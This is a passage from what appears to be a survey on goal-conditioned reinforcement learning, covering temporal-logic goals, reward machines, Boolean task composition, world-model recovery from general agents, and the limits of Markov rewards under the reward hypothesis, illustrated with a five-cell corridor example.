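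In cell 3 with q₀, the agent needs two moves to reach cell 1 and four more to reach cell 5, so the value is 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.531. Moving right would lead to cell 4 and a value of 0, so the agent moves left. In cell 3 with q₁, the goal is two moves to the right and the value is 0.81. The agent therefore acts differently in the same cell, as the instruction requires.

This resembles the earlier step of making the goal part of the state, except that q changes as the agent makes progress. Colas and colleagues describe simpler versions, in which a designer adds a feature by hand for a goal such as "jump twice". An automaton replaces these features and can be built for any LTL formula.

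The memory can become large. An automaton for visiting ten places in a fixed order needs 11 states, one for each number of places visited so far, from 0 to 10. If any order is allowed, it needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, one for each possible set of visited places.

Some goals never finish, such as patrolling between the two ends forever, written G F c₁ ∧ G F c₅. For these, researchers use Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite sequence if, while reading it, the automaton passes through certain states infinitely often.

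A reward machine is the same device with a reward attached to each transition. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, mention reward machines as a common way to represent temporal-logic goals. The rewards can also include penalties. Suppose an agent starts in cell 5 and can't satisfy the formula because it has to pass through cell 4 to reach cell 1. A reward machine could instead penalize the agent by 0.2 for entering cell 4 too early and still give a reward of 1 at the end. The round trip takes eight moves, so its value is 0.9⁸ − 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 0.25, and the agent should go. With a penalty of 0.5, the value would be about −0.02, and the agent should stay.

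### Policies that take a formula as input

An agent can learn a separate behaviour for each state of the automaton when the formula is fixed. A new formula has a new automaton, so a policy trained on other formulas cannot use state labels such as q₀ and q₁. It needs a description of what remains to be done instead.

*LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses the formula itself. A neural network encodes the formula's structure, and after every step the algorithm removes the parts already settled. When the corridor agent reaches cell 1, ¬c₄ U (c₁ ∧ F c₅) becomes F c₅. If it enters cell 4 first, the formula becomes false. The rewritten formula tracks what remains of the task, as the automaton's state does. The paper reports that its agents generalised to unseen instructions from sets of up to about 10³⁹ possible tasks, though only a tiny fraction of these could be tested.

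Jackermeier and colleagues see two drawbacks in this approach. The policy has to learn what the temporal operators mean, and the approach doesn't support tasks that go on forever. Other methods break the formula into subgoals and have a goal-conditioned policy pursue them one at a time, which can be short-sighted. For example, if the agent has to achieve subgoal *a* and then subgoal *b*, and it achieves *a* by entering a room that locks behind it, it may never be able to achieve *b*.

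Their own method builds the automaton and searches it for paths that satisfy the formula. Each step of a path becomes a pair of conditions, one to achieve and one to avoid. For the corridor, the steps are "achieve c₁, avoid c₄" and "achieve c₅, avoid nothing". The policy receives the whole remaining sequence, and an attention mechanism lets later steps influence how it carries out the current one.

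The conditions are short logical formulas, which helps with generalisation. Suppose an environment has four propositions, a, b, c and d, and a step is complete whenever a is true and c is false. Four combinations of truth values meet this condition, and the formula a ∧ ¬c covers them all. Given the formula rather than a list of the combinations, a policy that has separately learned to achieve a and to avoid c has a better chance of doing both together.

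Jackermeier and colleagues report that the method significantly outperformed earlier ones across a wide range of tasks. Tests in this field have also become harder. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025), for example, uses formulas such as

¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U (d ∧ (¬e U f))))

which means reaching b without touching a, then d without touching c, then f without touching e. It also adds formulas with longer sequences and more things to avoid.

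The "unseen" formulas in this work are new, but they consist of propositions that occurred in training. In Jackermeier and colleagues' network, each proposition has its own learned embedding, so a proposition that never occurred in training would have none. The method also assumes a known function that determines which propositions are true in each state, so someone still has to supply the tests for the basic goals.

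### And, or and not

Logical operations can also combine goals directly through their value functions. *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) considers tasks that end when the agent stops in one of several places. The tasks differ only in which of these places they reward.

Suppose the corridor agent can stop in any cell. Each move gives a reward of -0.1, and stopping gives 2 in a goal cell and 0 elsewhere. The goal cells are 1 and 5 for task A, and 3 and 5 for task B, so an agent given "A and B" should go to cell 5. Combining the two tasks' ordinary action values can't always produce this behaviour. In cell 2, moving left has a value of 1.9 for A and 1.7 for B, while moving right has a value of 1.7 for A and 1.9 for B. Taking the smaller value for each move gives a tie at 1.7. This happens because each value reflects only the best place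 to stop for that task, which for both tasks is a neighbouring cell.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore store an extended value, Q(s,g,a), for every state, stopping place and action. It is the return for going to g and stopping there, under the rewards of the task. During training, a large penalty for stopping anywhere else ensures that the agent really goes to g. The operations then act on each entry separately:

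- "A and B" takes the smaller of the two values;
- "A or B" takes the larger;
- "not A" adds the values for the task that wants every place to those for the task that wants none, and subtracts the values for A.

The table shows the results for an agent in cell 2 that takes the best action for each stopping place.

| Task | Stop in 1 | Stop in 2 | Stop in 3 | Stop in 4 | Stop in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
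| A | 1.9 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 1.7 |
| B | −0.1 | 0 | 1.9 | −0.2 | 1.7 |
| A and B | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 1.7 |
| A or B | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | −0.2 | 1.7 |
| Not A | −0.1 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | −0.3 |

The agent goes to the stopping place with the highest value in the row, which is correct in every case.

Earlier researchers had approximated "and" by averaging the rewards of the two tasks, but this also rewards stopping in places that are goals in only one task. In the example, stopping in cell 1 would give a reward of 1. If each move reduced the total reward by 0.6, an agent in cell 2 would get 0.4 by going to cell 1 and only 0.2 by going to cell 5, so it would wrongly stop in cell 1.

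With K well-chosen base tasks, the operations can produce 2^(2^K) different tasks. In a four-room grid, two base tasks gave 16. In a version with 40 goals, Nangue Tasse and colleagues needed 7 base tasks, while a method that could only combine tasks with "or" needed 40. They also trained two UVFAs on images from a simple video game, one for collecting blue objects and one for collecting squares. Without further training, the agent could collect objects that were blue or square, objects that were both, or objects that were exactly one of the two.

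The proofs assume no discounting and require all tasks to have the same deterministic dynamics and the same rewards except at terminal states. For the full set of logical laws to hold, the reward at each terminal state must also be one of only two values.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) show in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* that, under these conditions, two sets of values are enough, one for the task that wants every place and one for the task that wants none. The table shows this, since each column contains only two different numbers. The agent can therefore assemble the values for any task by copying the higher number for each wanted place and the lower number for the rest. Learning more base tasks didn't improve performance in their experiments. The number of composite tasks is huge only because there are so many ways to choose a set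 of wanted places, and the agent's skill is still ordinary goal-reaching.

The method's guarantee does not hold when actions have random outcomes. In the first environment of the earlier X, Y and Z example, one action is certain to satisfy "X or Y", but the larger of the separate values for X and Y is only 0.5. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof show that, in the worst case, every set of wanted places may need its own policy. This may matter less in practice, since Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that their composed policies were optimal or very close to it in tests with random outcomes.

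"And" also has a narrower meaning here than in everyday instructions: one stopping place must satisfy both tasks. "Cell 1 and cell 5" therefore has no solution, although visiting both cells is easy. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the algebra was designed for shortest-path problems, which don't restrict the route. Skill Machines, a 2024 method that Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof describe, adds conditions on the route. An automaton tracks progress through an LTL task, and in each automaton state the agent follows a policy composed with the Boolean operations.

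### Why behaviours don't combine like goals

Abel and Ho give an example of what goes wrong when an agent combines behaviours instead of goals. A rat's goal can be to reach a big cheese and a small blue one, or to reach the big cheese and a small pink one. The best route for each goal detours to the small cheese. Averaging the two routes may cancel the detours and send the rat straight to the big cheese, so it misses both small ones. The best behaviour for the combined goal is to collect both small cheeses on the way to the big one.

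To avoid this, the agent has to combine the goals before working out the best behaviour. The Boolean algebra does this for stopping places, since the agent chooses its action only after combining the values. For the rat, the state would also have to record which cheeses it has eaten, so that "all three eaten" would be an ordinary state to reach. An automaton adds this kind of record when the environment's state lacks it.

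Abel and Ho use the example to separate the form of a goal from its meaning, which they take to be a preference among behaviours. They also compare how expressive different goal languages are.

### Goals in ordinary language

Natural language can describe all of the goals above, and people don't have to learn a notation to use it. Colas and colleagues list examples from the literature such as "sort objects by size" and "open the yellow door after you open a purple door". A network turns the sentence into an embedding, which the policy receives as its goal. Training usually adjusts the embedding together with the policy or the reward function.

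An automaton can check whether an LTL formula has been satisfied, but a goal given as a sentence needs a separate test. In many of the systems that Colas and colleagues survey, the environment's programmers wrote a test for each type of sentence. In others, a classifier is trained to predict whether a state satisfies a sentence, using either expert examples or descriptions of what the agent did while exploring. A third approach trains a network to turn the sentence into a specific target, such as a particular arrangement of objects. The agent can then use an ordinary distance test, but reaching the target achieves the goal only if the target fits the sentence.

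Language models can also choose the goals. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models*, trained a vision-language model to set goals in Craftax-Classic, a simpler version of the survival game Craftax. The model receives the current image, a description of it and an instruction, and lists goals in order of priority. The policy receives an embedding of this list and learns with PPO.

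The game's rules determine whether the agent has unlocked each of 22 achievements. The training data for judging whether a goal suits the current situation came from other language models. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote planning code that set goals for an agent during 90 million steps of play. Qi and colleagues treated these goals as the preferred answers and automatically created worse ones, for instance by taking goals from an earlier or later point in the same game. This produced 2 million pairs covering 43 distinct goals, with no human labelling.

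The resulting agent had the highest success rate on 15 of the achievements and the second highest on the other seven. It also collected diamonds earlier than the agents it was compared with. But learning the judgements isn't enough. Two models fine-tuned on the same pairs in other ways learned to tell preferred answers from rejected ones almost perfectly, yet the agents they guided improved only a little. Qi and colleagues suggest that many of the rejected answers were too easy to recognise.

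### What competence at many goals reveals

Intuitively, an agent that can achieve a rich enough set of goals must have learned a good deal about its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of this in *General agents contain world models*. Anyone who can query a sufficiently capable goal-conditioned policy can recover a world model, meaning an estimate of the transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), from the policy's choices alone.

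The goals are LTL formulas built from steps such as "eventually reach this state" or "be in this state next". A composite goal is a sequence of these steps, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth n is the number of steps in the longest one. For every composite goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The recovered estimate P̂ then satisfies

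|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of 0.5, a perfect agent with a maximum depth of 51 gives an estimate within 0.1 of the true value. An agent that succeeds half as often as an optimal agent gives the same precision at a depth of 101. Rare transitions are harder to recover. If the probability is 0.001, the error bound for both agents is about 0.006, six times the probability itself.

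The proof uses goals that make the agent choose between two incompatible outcomes. Suppose the agent must try action a in state s 100 times, and its first move commits it to predicting either that at most k tries will lead to s′ or that more than k will. If each try has a 0.1 probability of leading to s′, a capable agent will predict "more than k" when k is small and switch to "at most k" when k is around 10. Dividing the value of k at which it switches by 100 gives an estimate of the probability.

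This procedure depends on the theorem's assumptions. The agent must be able to return to s after each try, so every state must be reachable from every other. The environment must also have finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that don't change over time. The agent must observe the full state and follow a deterministic policy. It doesn't matter how the agent was trained or what kind of network it uses.

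The result doesn't extend to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only has to be optimal for goals about the next state, its policy implies no useful bound on any transition probability. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. Its choice between two actions is the same whether their chances of success are 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.3 and 0.1.

The theorem also gives no useful bound for agents that only reach single target states, even distant ones, because these goals have a depth of 1. In the example with X, Y and Z, such an agent can take the first action for X, the second for Y and the third for Z, and be optimal in both versions of the environment, so its choices don't determine the probabilities.

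To test the method on imperfect agents, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that observe only part of the state, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model.

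Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" way to build a general agent, since any method that succeeds must learn the dynamics anyway. This claim is about the information in the policy, and they acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. The term *world model* adds to the confusion because it can also refer to a video generator or a learned simulator, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. A policy that meets the theorem's conditions need not contain either one as a separate component.

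## When a goal can be written as a reward

Sutton's reward hypothesis, stated in 2004, holds that all goals and purposes "can be well thought of as" maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. It also appears in his textbook with Andrew Barto, and Michael Littman discussed it in a 2017 lecture. John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain that if both McCarthy and Sutton are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

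To test the hypothesis, one has to define a goal without mentioning reward and then decide when a reward counts as expressing that goal. Whether the hypothesis holds depends heavily on both choices.

### Goals as acceptable behaviour

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to an agent, Bob, through a Markov reward. They consider three kinds of task:

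- A set of acceptable policies divides all deterministic policies, which choose one fixed action in each state, into good and bad.
- A policy ordering ranks these policies, though it may leave some pairs unranked.
- A trajectory ordering ranks sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. For example, Alice might want Bob to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or failing that, a subgoal in under twenty.

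A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all have the same value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower value. A looser version lets the acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable policy. If the goal is instead an ordering of policies or trajectories, the reward expresses it when the policies' values or the trajectories' discounted returns follow the same order.

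One task that no Markov reward can express is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. The corridor has the same problem. Suppose an episode can start in any of the five cells, and the acceptable policies are "always left" and "always right". If some reward made both of them optimal, the following would hold:

1. Some policy is best from every cell at once, so a policy with the best average over all starting cells must also be best from each one.
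2. "Always left" and "always right" are therefore both best from each cell, which makes left and right equally good moves everywhere.
3. Any policy that takes a best move in every cell is optimal.
4. All 32 policies are therefore optimal, including one that paces between cells 1 and 2 forever.

The looser version also fails. If "always left" is not optimal, changing its move in some single cell must improve it. The improved policy mixes directions, so an unacceptable policy scores higher than an acceptable one.

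Abel and colleagues' other main example resembles the logical operation XOR, or "exclusive or". There are two states and two actions, and the agent must choose each action in exactly one state. Suppose the agent alternates between rooms A and B whatever it does, and presses button 1 or button 2 in each. With a discount of 0.9 and a start in room A, the value of a policy is

[ r(A, its button in A) + 0.9 · r(B, its button in B) ] / (1 − 0.81)

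If the goal is to press different buttons in rooms A and B, the policy "1 in A, 2 in B" must earn more reward than "1 in A, 1 in B". These policies differ only in room B, so r(B,2), the reward for pressing button 2 there, must be larger than r(B,1). But "2 in A, 1 in B" must also earn more than "2 in A, 2 in B", so r(B,1) must be larger than r(B,2). No Markov reward satisfies both conditions, because the reward for pressing a button in room B can't depend on which button the agent pressed in room A.

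A third failure occurs when two policies differ only in states the agent never reaches. If the corridor agent always starts in cell 3, "always left" never takes it to cells 4 and 5. A policy that moves left in cells 1 to 3 and right in cells 4 and 5 produces exactly the same behaviour, so no reward can rank one above the other.

The general theorem is that each of the three kinds of task includes tasks that no Markov reward can express in certain environments. To estimate how common this is, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are probably harder to express than the tasks people usually have in mind, because their policies need not have anything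 in common.

For a known finite environment, Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. However, even if a task can be expressed as a reward in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both, so Alice may need to know which environment Bob will be in.

### The best policy or the whole ranking

The hypothesis looks much more plausible if a reward only has to make one desired policy optimal. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that any deterministic policy whose choices depend only on the current state is optimal under some Markov reward. For example, the reward can be 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for any other.

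They still require a reward to rank all policies correctly. Training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to distinguish between the imperfect policies that training does find.

Bowling and colleagues define goals as preferences over outcomes, without reference to the environment. They object to defining goals by policies because a goal that already specifies what to do in every state leaves the agent nothing to work out. With the goal "reach cell 5", the agent still has to find the route.

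### Preferences over histories

In this account, an outcome is a history, meaning a finite sequence of observations and actions. Because outcomes can be random, a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over histories. One policy is at least as good as another if its distribution over histories ranks at least as high as the other's at every length beyond some point.

Bowling and colleagues start with four axioms from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 utility theory. In these axioms, A, B and C are distributions over histories, and pA + (1 − p)C means getting A with probability p and C otherwise.

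- Completeness: for any A and B, at least one is as good as the other. Someone may be indifferent between an apple and a banana, but someone who has no view on how justice compares with mercy violates this axiom.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Preferring cell 1 to cell 3, cell 3 to cell 5 and cell 5 to cell 1 violates it.
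- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose a designer prefers fast delivery to slow delivery, but would accept slow delivery to avoid even the smallest chance of an injury. Mixing fast delivery with any chance of injury makes it worse than slow delivery, and with no chance of injury it is better, so there is no break-even point.

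If the preferences satisfy all four axioms, we can assign each history h a utility u(h) such that preferred distributions over histories have higher expected utility. The agent is then maximising expected utility, but u(h) may depend on the whole history in any way.

A fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, makes a Markov reward possible. Let t be a single transition, and let t·A be the distribution A with t added before every history. The axiom requires t·A to be better than t·B by γ(t) times as much as A is better than B, where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1. Lotteries make it possible to state "by how much" without using utilities. Writing γ for γ(t), the two sides below must be equally good:

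[1/(1 + γ)] t·A + [γ/(1 + γ)] B ~ [1/(1 + γ)] t·B + [γ/(1 + γ)] A

When γ(t) is 1, both weights are one half. A person who faces a coin toss between a good history and a bad one, with t coming before one of them, then doesn't care which one t delays. When γ(t) is 0.9, delaying the good history is worse than delaying the bad one, and the two options are equally good only if the delayed history has a probability of 1/1.9 ≈ 0.526 in each. So an earlier event can shrink or erase the difference between two continuations, but it can't reverse the difference or create a new one.

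Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The empty history has a utility of 0. The discount may differ between transitions, whereas most reinforcement learning uses a fixed discount. The preferences determine the reward and discount functions, except for the scale of the reward.

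### Reaching a state passes, a sequence fails

The goal of reaching cell 5 satisfies all five axioms. Take the transitions to be moves between cells. A move that enters cell 5 has a reward of 1 and a discount of 0, and every other move has a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.9. For a walk from cell 1 to cell 5, followed by anything at all, the utility is

0 + 0.9 · (0 + 0.9 · (0 + 0.9 · (1 + 0 · u(rest)))) = 0.729

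Schaul and colleagues used this rule for the UVFA. The zero discount makes all continuations equally good once the agent reaches the goal, and any other move reduces the difference in value between two continuations by a tenth. The goal ranks distributions by an expected utility, so the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms hold.

The reward also sets how much a delay matters, which the words "reach cell 5" don't specify. With these numbers, arriving for certain in three moves is as good as an 81% chance of arriving in one. If the discount on the other moves were 1, only the chance of arriving would matter. Both versions satisfy the axioms, so the designer has to choose between them.

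The goal "visit cell 1, then cell 5" violates temporal γ-indifference if the agent observes only its current cell. A walk from cell 2 to cell 5 and a walk from cell 2 to cell 4 have equal value, because neither visits cell 1. If a move from cell 1 to cell 2 comes before each walk, only the walk to cell 5 succeeds. No choice of γ(t) allows an earlier move to create a difference in value between two walks that were equal without it.

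The XOR task violates the same axiom, because pressing a different button in room A reverses which button is better in room B. The example with unreachable cells fails instead because both policies produce the same distribution of histories, so in Bowling and colleagues' account no goal can rank one above the other.

### Requiring 95% success

Suppose someone cares only that a robot succeeds at least 95% of the time. They prefer a 96% success rate to 94%. Now suppose a coin toss comes first, and tails guarantees failure. The overall success rates fall to 48% and 47%, both below 95%, so the person no longer has a preference. Independence requires the original preference to remain when the coin toss is added, so this goal violates it.

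The 95% requirement applies to a policy's success rate, whereas rewards score individual attempts. If success is worth x and failure is worth y, a policy that succeeds with probability p has an expected score of px + (1 − p)y. When x is larger than y, this score rises in a straight line with p, so it can't jump at 95% and stay flat elsewhere. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) prove a similar result for a 50% threshold in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. Even a score that depends on the whole trajectory can't express the requirement.

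A robot that simply maximises its success rate will still meet the requirement whenever it is possible to do so. The difference matters when the designer also cares about something else, such as cost. Suppose there are three routes:

| Route | Success rate | Cost | Success rate minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99% | 10 | 89 |
| Middle | 96% | 4 | 92 |
| Cheap | 90% | 1 | 89 |

The designer wants the cheapest route that succeeds at least 95% of the time, which is the middle one. A reward of 1 for each percentage point of success, minus the cost, selects that route. But if repairs raise the cheap route's success rate to 94%, its score rises to 93 and the robot takes it, even though it still falls short of 95%. A larger reward for success would correct this, but the designer would have to find new weights whenever the routes changed. Bowling and colleagues show that goals of this kind,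 which maximise one reward subject to a limit on another, can violate both independence and continuity.

This counts against the reward hypothesis only if the 95% requirement is a reasonable goal. The coin toss makes it look unreasonable, because the person would accept the 94% method before the toss to save a penny but want the 96% method back if the coin landed heads. But regulators and customers do set minimum success rates, and they usually apply them to a product's record over many uses rather than to one attempt after a coin toss. Subramani and colleagues raise the same question about the objectives in their own proofs. Bowling and colleagues' theorem doesn't settle the question, because it shows which preferences a reward can express, not that every sensible goal satisfies the axioms.

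### Several objectives, risk and what remains possible

Skalse and Abate study three common classes of goal, using a fixed discount and requiring the reward to rank every policy correctly. For goals that combine several rewards, they prove that a single Markov reward can replace them only if the goal ranks policies by a weighted sum of those rewards. Except in degenerate cases, this excludes giving one reward strict priority over another, maximising whichever reward is lowest, and counting how many rewards reach a threshold.

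Suppose a designer scores an agent in cell 3 of a corridor by its probability of reaching whichever end it is less likely to reach. "Always left" and "always right" both score 0, and tossing a coin for the direction scores 0.5. With a reward of w for reaching the left end and 1 − w for reaching the right, the coin toss's expected reward is the average of the expected rewards for the two fixed directions. It can't be higher than both, so no choice of w produces the designer's ranking.

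The second class is goals that involve an attitude to risk. Many people would rather have a guaranteed reward of 5 than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists represent this preference by applying a concave function to the total reward, so that each further gain counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a fixed discount of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce such a function over all conceivable trajectories. The only possible changes to the total are multiplying it by a positive constant and adding a constant, neither of which changes the attitude to risk.

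The fixed discount is an important condition here. Let G be an undiscounted sum of rewards that are never negative, and let the person's utility be 1 − e^(−0.1G), a standard risk-averse function. If a reward of r comes before a total of G, then

1 − e^(−0.1(r + G)) = (1 − e^(−0.1r)) + e^(−0.1r) · (1 − e^(−0.1G))

This has the form of Bowling and colleagues' theorem, with a new reward of 1 − e^(−0.1r) and a discount of e^(−0.1r). The certain 5 is worth about 0.393 and the gamble about 0.334. A discount that varies between transitions can therefore express some attitudes to risk that a fixed discount can't.

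Skalse and Abate call their third class modal because these goals concern what the agent could do rather than what it does. An example is "always be able to return to the start". If the agent starts in cell 1 and a one-way door leads from cell 3 to cell 4, going through the door breaks this instruction, but the same move is harmless in the ordinary corridor. A designer can write a suitable reward for either corridor, but no single reward works for both. The designer must therefore find out in advance which states have no way back, which defeats the purpose of having an agent learn about an unknown environment.

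### Seventeen ways to specify an objective

Since Markov rewards leave so much out, Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they determined whether one formalism could express every ranking of policies that the other could, in every finite environment. Five formalisms can each express something that none of the other four can:

| Formalism | How it scores a policy | Example in the corridor |
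|---|---|---|
| Regularised reinforcement learning | Discounted reward minus a penalty that depends on the action probabilities | Move as unpredictably as possible |
| Outer nonlinear Markov rewards | A function of the expected discounted reward | Treat all policies worth at least 0.6 as equally good |
| Reward machines | Discounted rewards that depend on an automaton's state | Visit cell 1, then cell 5 |
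| Linear temporal logic | The probability that a formula is true | Never enter cell 4 |
| Limit-average rewards | The average reward per step in the long run | Spend as much time as possible in cell 5 |

The goal "never enter cell 4" illustrates one of the differences. Suppose an agent that always stayed in cells 1 to 3 now has a one-in-a-million chance of stepping into cell 4 each time it is in cell 3. If it keeps returning to cell 3, it will almost surely enter cell 4 eventually, so its score under temporal logic drops from 1 to 0. The value of a discounted reward hardly changes, because most of the risk lies far in the future. No Markov reward or reward machine can produce such a sudden drop.

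The alternatives also have limits. A temporal-logic formula is either true or false, so it can't strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment. Finite delays don't affect a limit-average reward, so an agent that reaches cell 5 after 400 steps and stays there scores the same as one that does so after four.

Some formalisms can express far more, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive ones are practical to optimise in general. One of them may need a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, which makes 50 for the corridor. They compare the formalisms only for policies that depend on the current state, with a fixed discount, and don't assess how hard each formalism is to optimise. Abel and Ho see a similar trade-off between what a goal language can express and how easily an agent can compute with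 it. They leave open which axioms goals should satisfy.

### What memory can repair

Defenders of the reward hypothesis can reply that many of these failures come from giving the agent too little information. If the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the reward for a transition t after a history h can be the resulting change in utility:

r(t;h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so the fifth axiom is no longer necessary. Often the agent needs to remember only a little of that history. For "always move in the same direction", we can add the last move to the state and reward the agent for repeating it. For "visit cell 1, then cell 5", an automaton can record whether the agent has visited cell 1 yet.

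In general, however, the reward may depend on everything that has happened. A corridor agent with a fixed starting cell can make over a million different sequences of 20 moves. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) points out that even in small environments, the number of possible histories grows so quickly that storing a policy that depends on the full history soon becomes infeasible. For the same reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that history-dependent rewards are a reasonable target for learning. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute them.

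Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, works out how much of the history is really necessary. The paper studies decisions over a fixed number of periods by someone whose preferences depend on past consumption, for example because they have become used to a high standard of living. It merges two histories if they meet three conditions:

- They end in the same physical state.
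- Every future plan is equally good after either history.
- They still meet these conditions after any shared next step.

Under Haskell's axioms and some technical assumptions, the remaining memory is the smallest that allows the preferences to be evaluated step by step. If the feasible choices meet further conditions, planning with this memory gives a policy that is also optimal for the full history.

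For the goal "visit cell 1, then cell 5", the same kind of merging would keep only the agent's cell and its progress on the task, however long the history. But it can't remove distinctions the goal requires. If an agent has to visit ten places in any order, for example, the state must still record which ones it has visited.

Memory helps less when a goal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives a random reward of 0 or 1 and then chooses another reward of 0 or 1. Suppose its score is the average total reward minus three times the variance of the total. The agent should choose the opposite of its first reward, because the total is then always 1 and the score is 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. They attribute the problem to temporal γ-indifference and say that a larger state can solve it. If the agent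 remembers its first reward, a Markov reward can indeed make the right choice optimal.

But the variance penalty also violates independence. A guaranteed total of 1 scores 1, and a guaranteed total of 0 scores 0. If each is mixed half and half with a guaranteed 0, the better option becomes an even chance of 1 or 0, which scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, while the worse option still scores 0. This reverses the ranking, so no utility for individual histories can reproduce the penalized objective, however much the agent remembers.

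Haskell's axioms don't include independence, so his method covers some preferences that no expected sum of rewards can represent. They do include dynamic consistency, which means that if two plans are equally good after every possible next event, they must be equally good beforehand. The 95% requirement violates this too. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and one plan succeeds 100% of the time after heads and 90% after tails, while another succeeds 95% of the time after heads and never after tails. Both plans meet the requirement after heads and neither does after tails, so they are equally good after either result. Before the toss, their success rates are 95% and 47.5%, so only the first plan is acceptable.

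A designer could instead require the robot to succeed in at least 95 of its next 100 attempts. This is a condition on a single long history, so a robot that counts its successes can receive a reward for meeting it. However, it is a different goal. If attempts are independent, a robot with a 96% success rate meets the condition about 79% of the time, and one with a 94% success rate meets it about 44% of the time.

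## What many goals change in the question of reward

A goal-conditioned agent can go to any cell of the corridor on command, so the reward for reaching one particular cell doesn't describe everything it does. Rewriting the problem over pairs of state and goal gives the agent a single scalar reward to maximise. Neither fact is evidence for or against the reward hypothesis, because the designer supplies each goal's reward and probability beforehand.

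### What the average over goals leaves out

A designer can add more than the goal to the state. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) combines the state, the goal and the number of steps remaining into one extended state, and uses the average value over a starting distribution as the single objective. In the corridor, (2, 5, 3) would mean that the agent is in cell 2 and has three steps to reach cell 5. The starting distribution has to be specified separately.

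The distribution of goals matters because it determines how much failure at each goal lowers an agent's average success rate. Suppose agent A reaches goal 1 in 99% of attempts and goal 5 in 60%, while agent B reaches each in 80%. If the two goals are equally common, B has the higher average, 80% to 79.5%. If goal 1 comes up 60% of the time and goal 5 the other 40%, A has the higher average, 83.4% to 80%. An agent that could be best at every goal would avoid this trade-off, but real networks have limited capacity.

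Discounting also gives nearby goals more weight, even if nobody intends it to. With a discount of 0.9, an agent loses 0.9 if it never reaches a goal one step away, but only 0.12 if it never reaches a goal 20 steps away. The average therefore favours training on nearby goals, even if the user cares equally about distant ones.

The average also takes the current goal as given. If the corridor agent could choose its own goal and kept the same reward, it would choose the cell it was already in and collect 1 immediately. A similar problem occurs in VIC, a 2016 method that rewards an agent when a classifier can tell from its behavior which goal it is pursuing, and adjusts the goal probabilities to increase that reward. Lintunen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024), in *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL*, explain that these probabilities collapse onto a handful of goals.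 A later method, DIAYN, prevents the collapse by keeping all goals equally likely, but the agent then keeps practicing goals that teach it little.

Lintunen and colleagues instead favour goals that, when practised, most improve the classifier across all goals. With 20 goals, the goal probabilities didn't collapse in any of three simulated environments. In one of them, the agent's behaviours became distinguishable earlier than with equal probabilities, although this finding rests on comparing plots of its attempts by eye. Choosing goals becomes another reward problem, with learning progress as the reward, and the researchers had to decide that this progress was worth pursuing.

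### The goal input as memory

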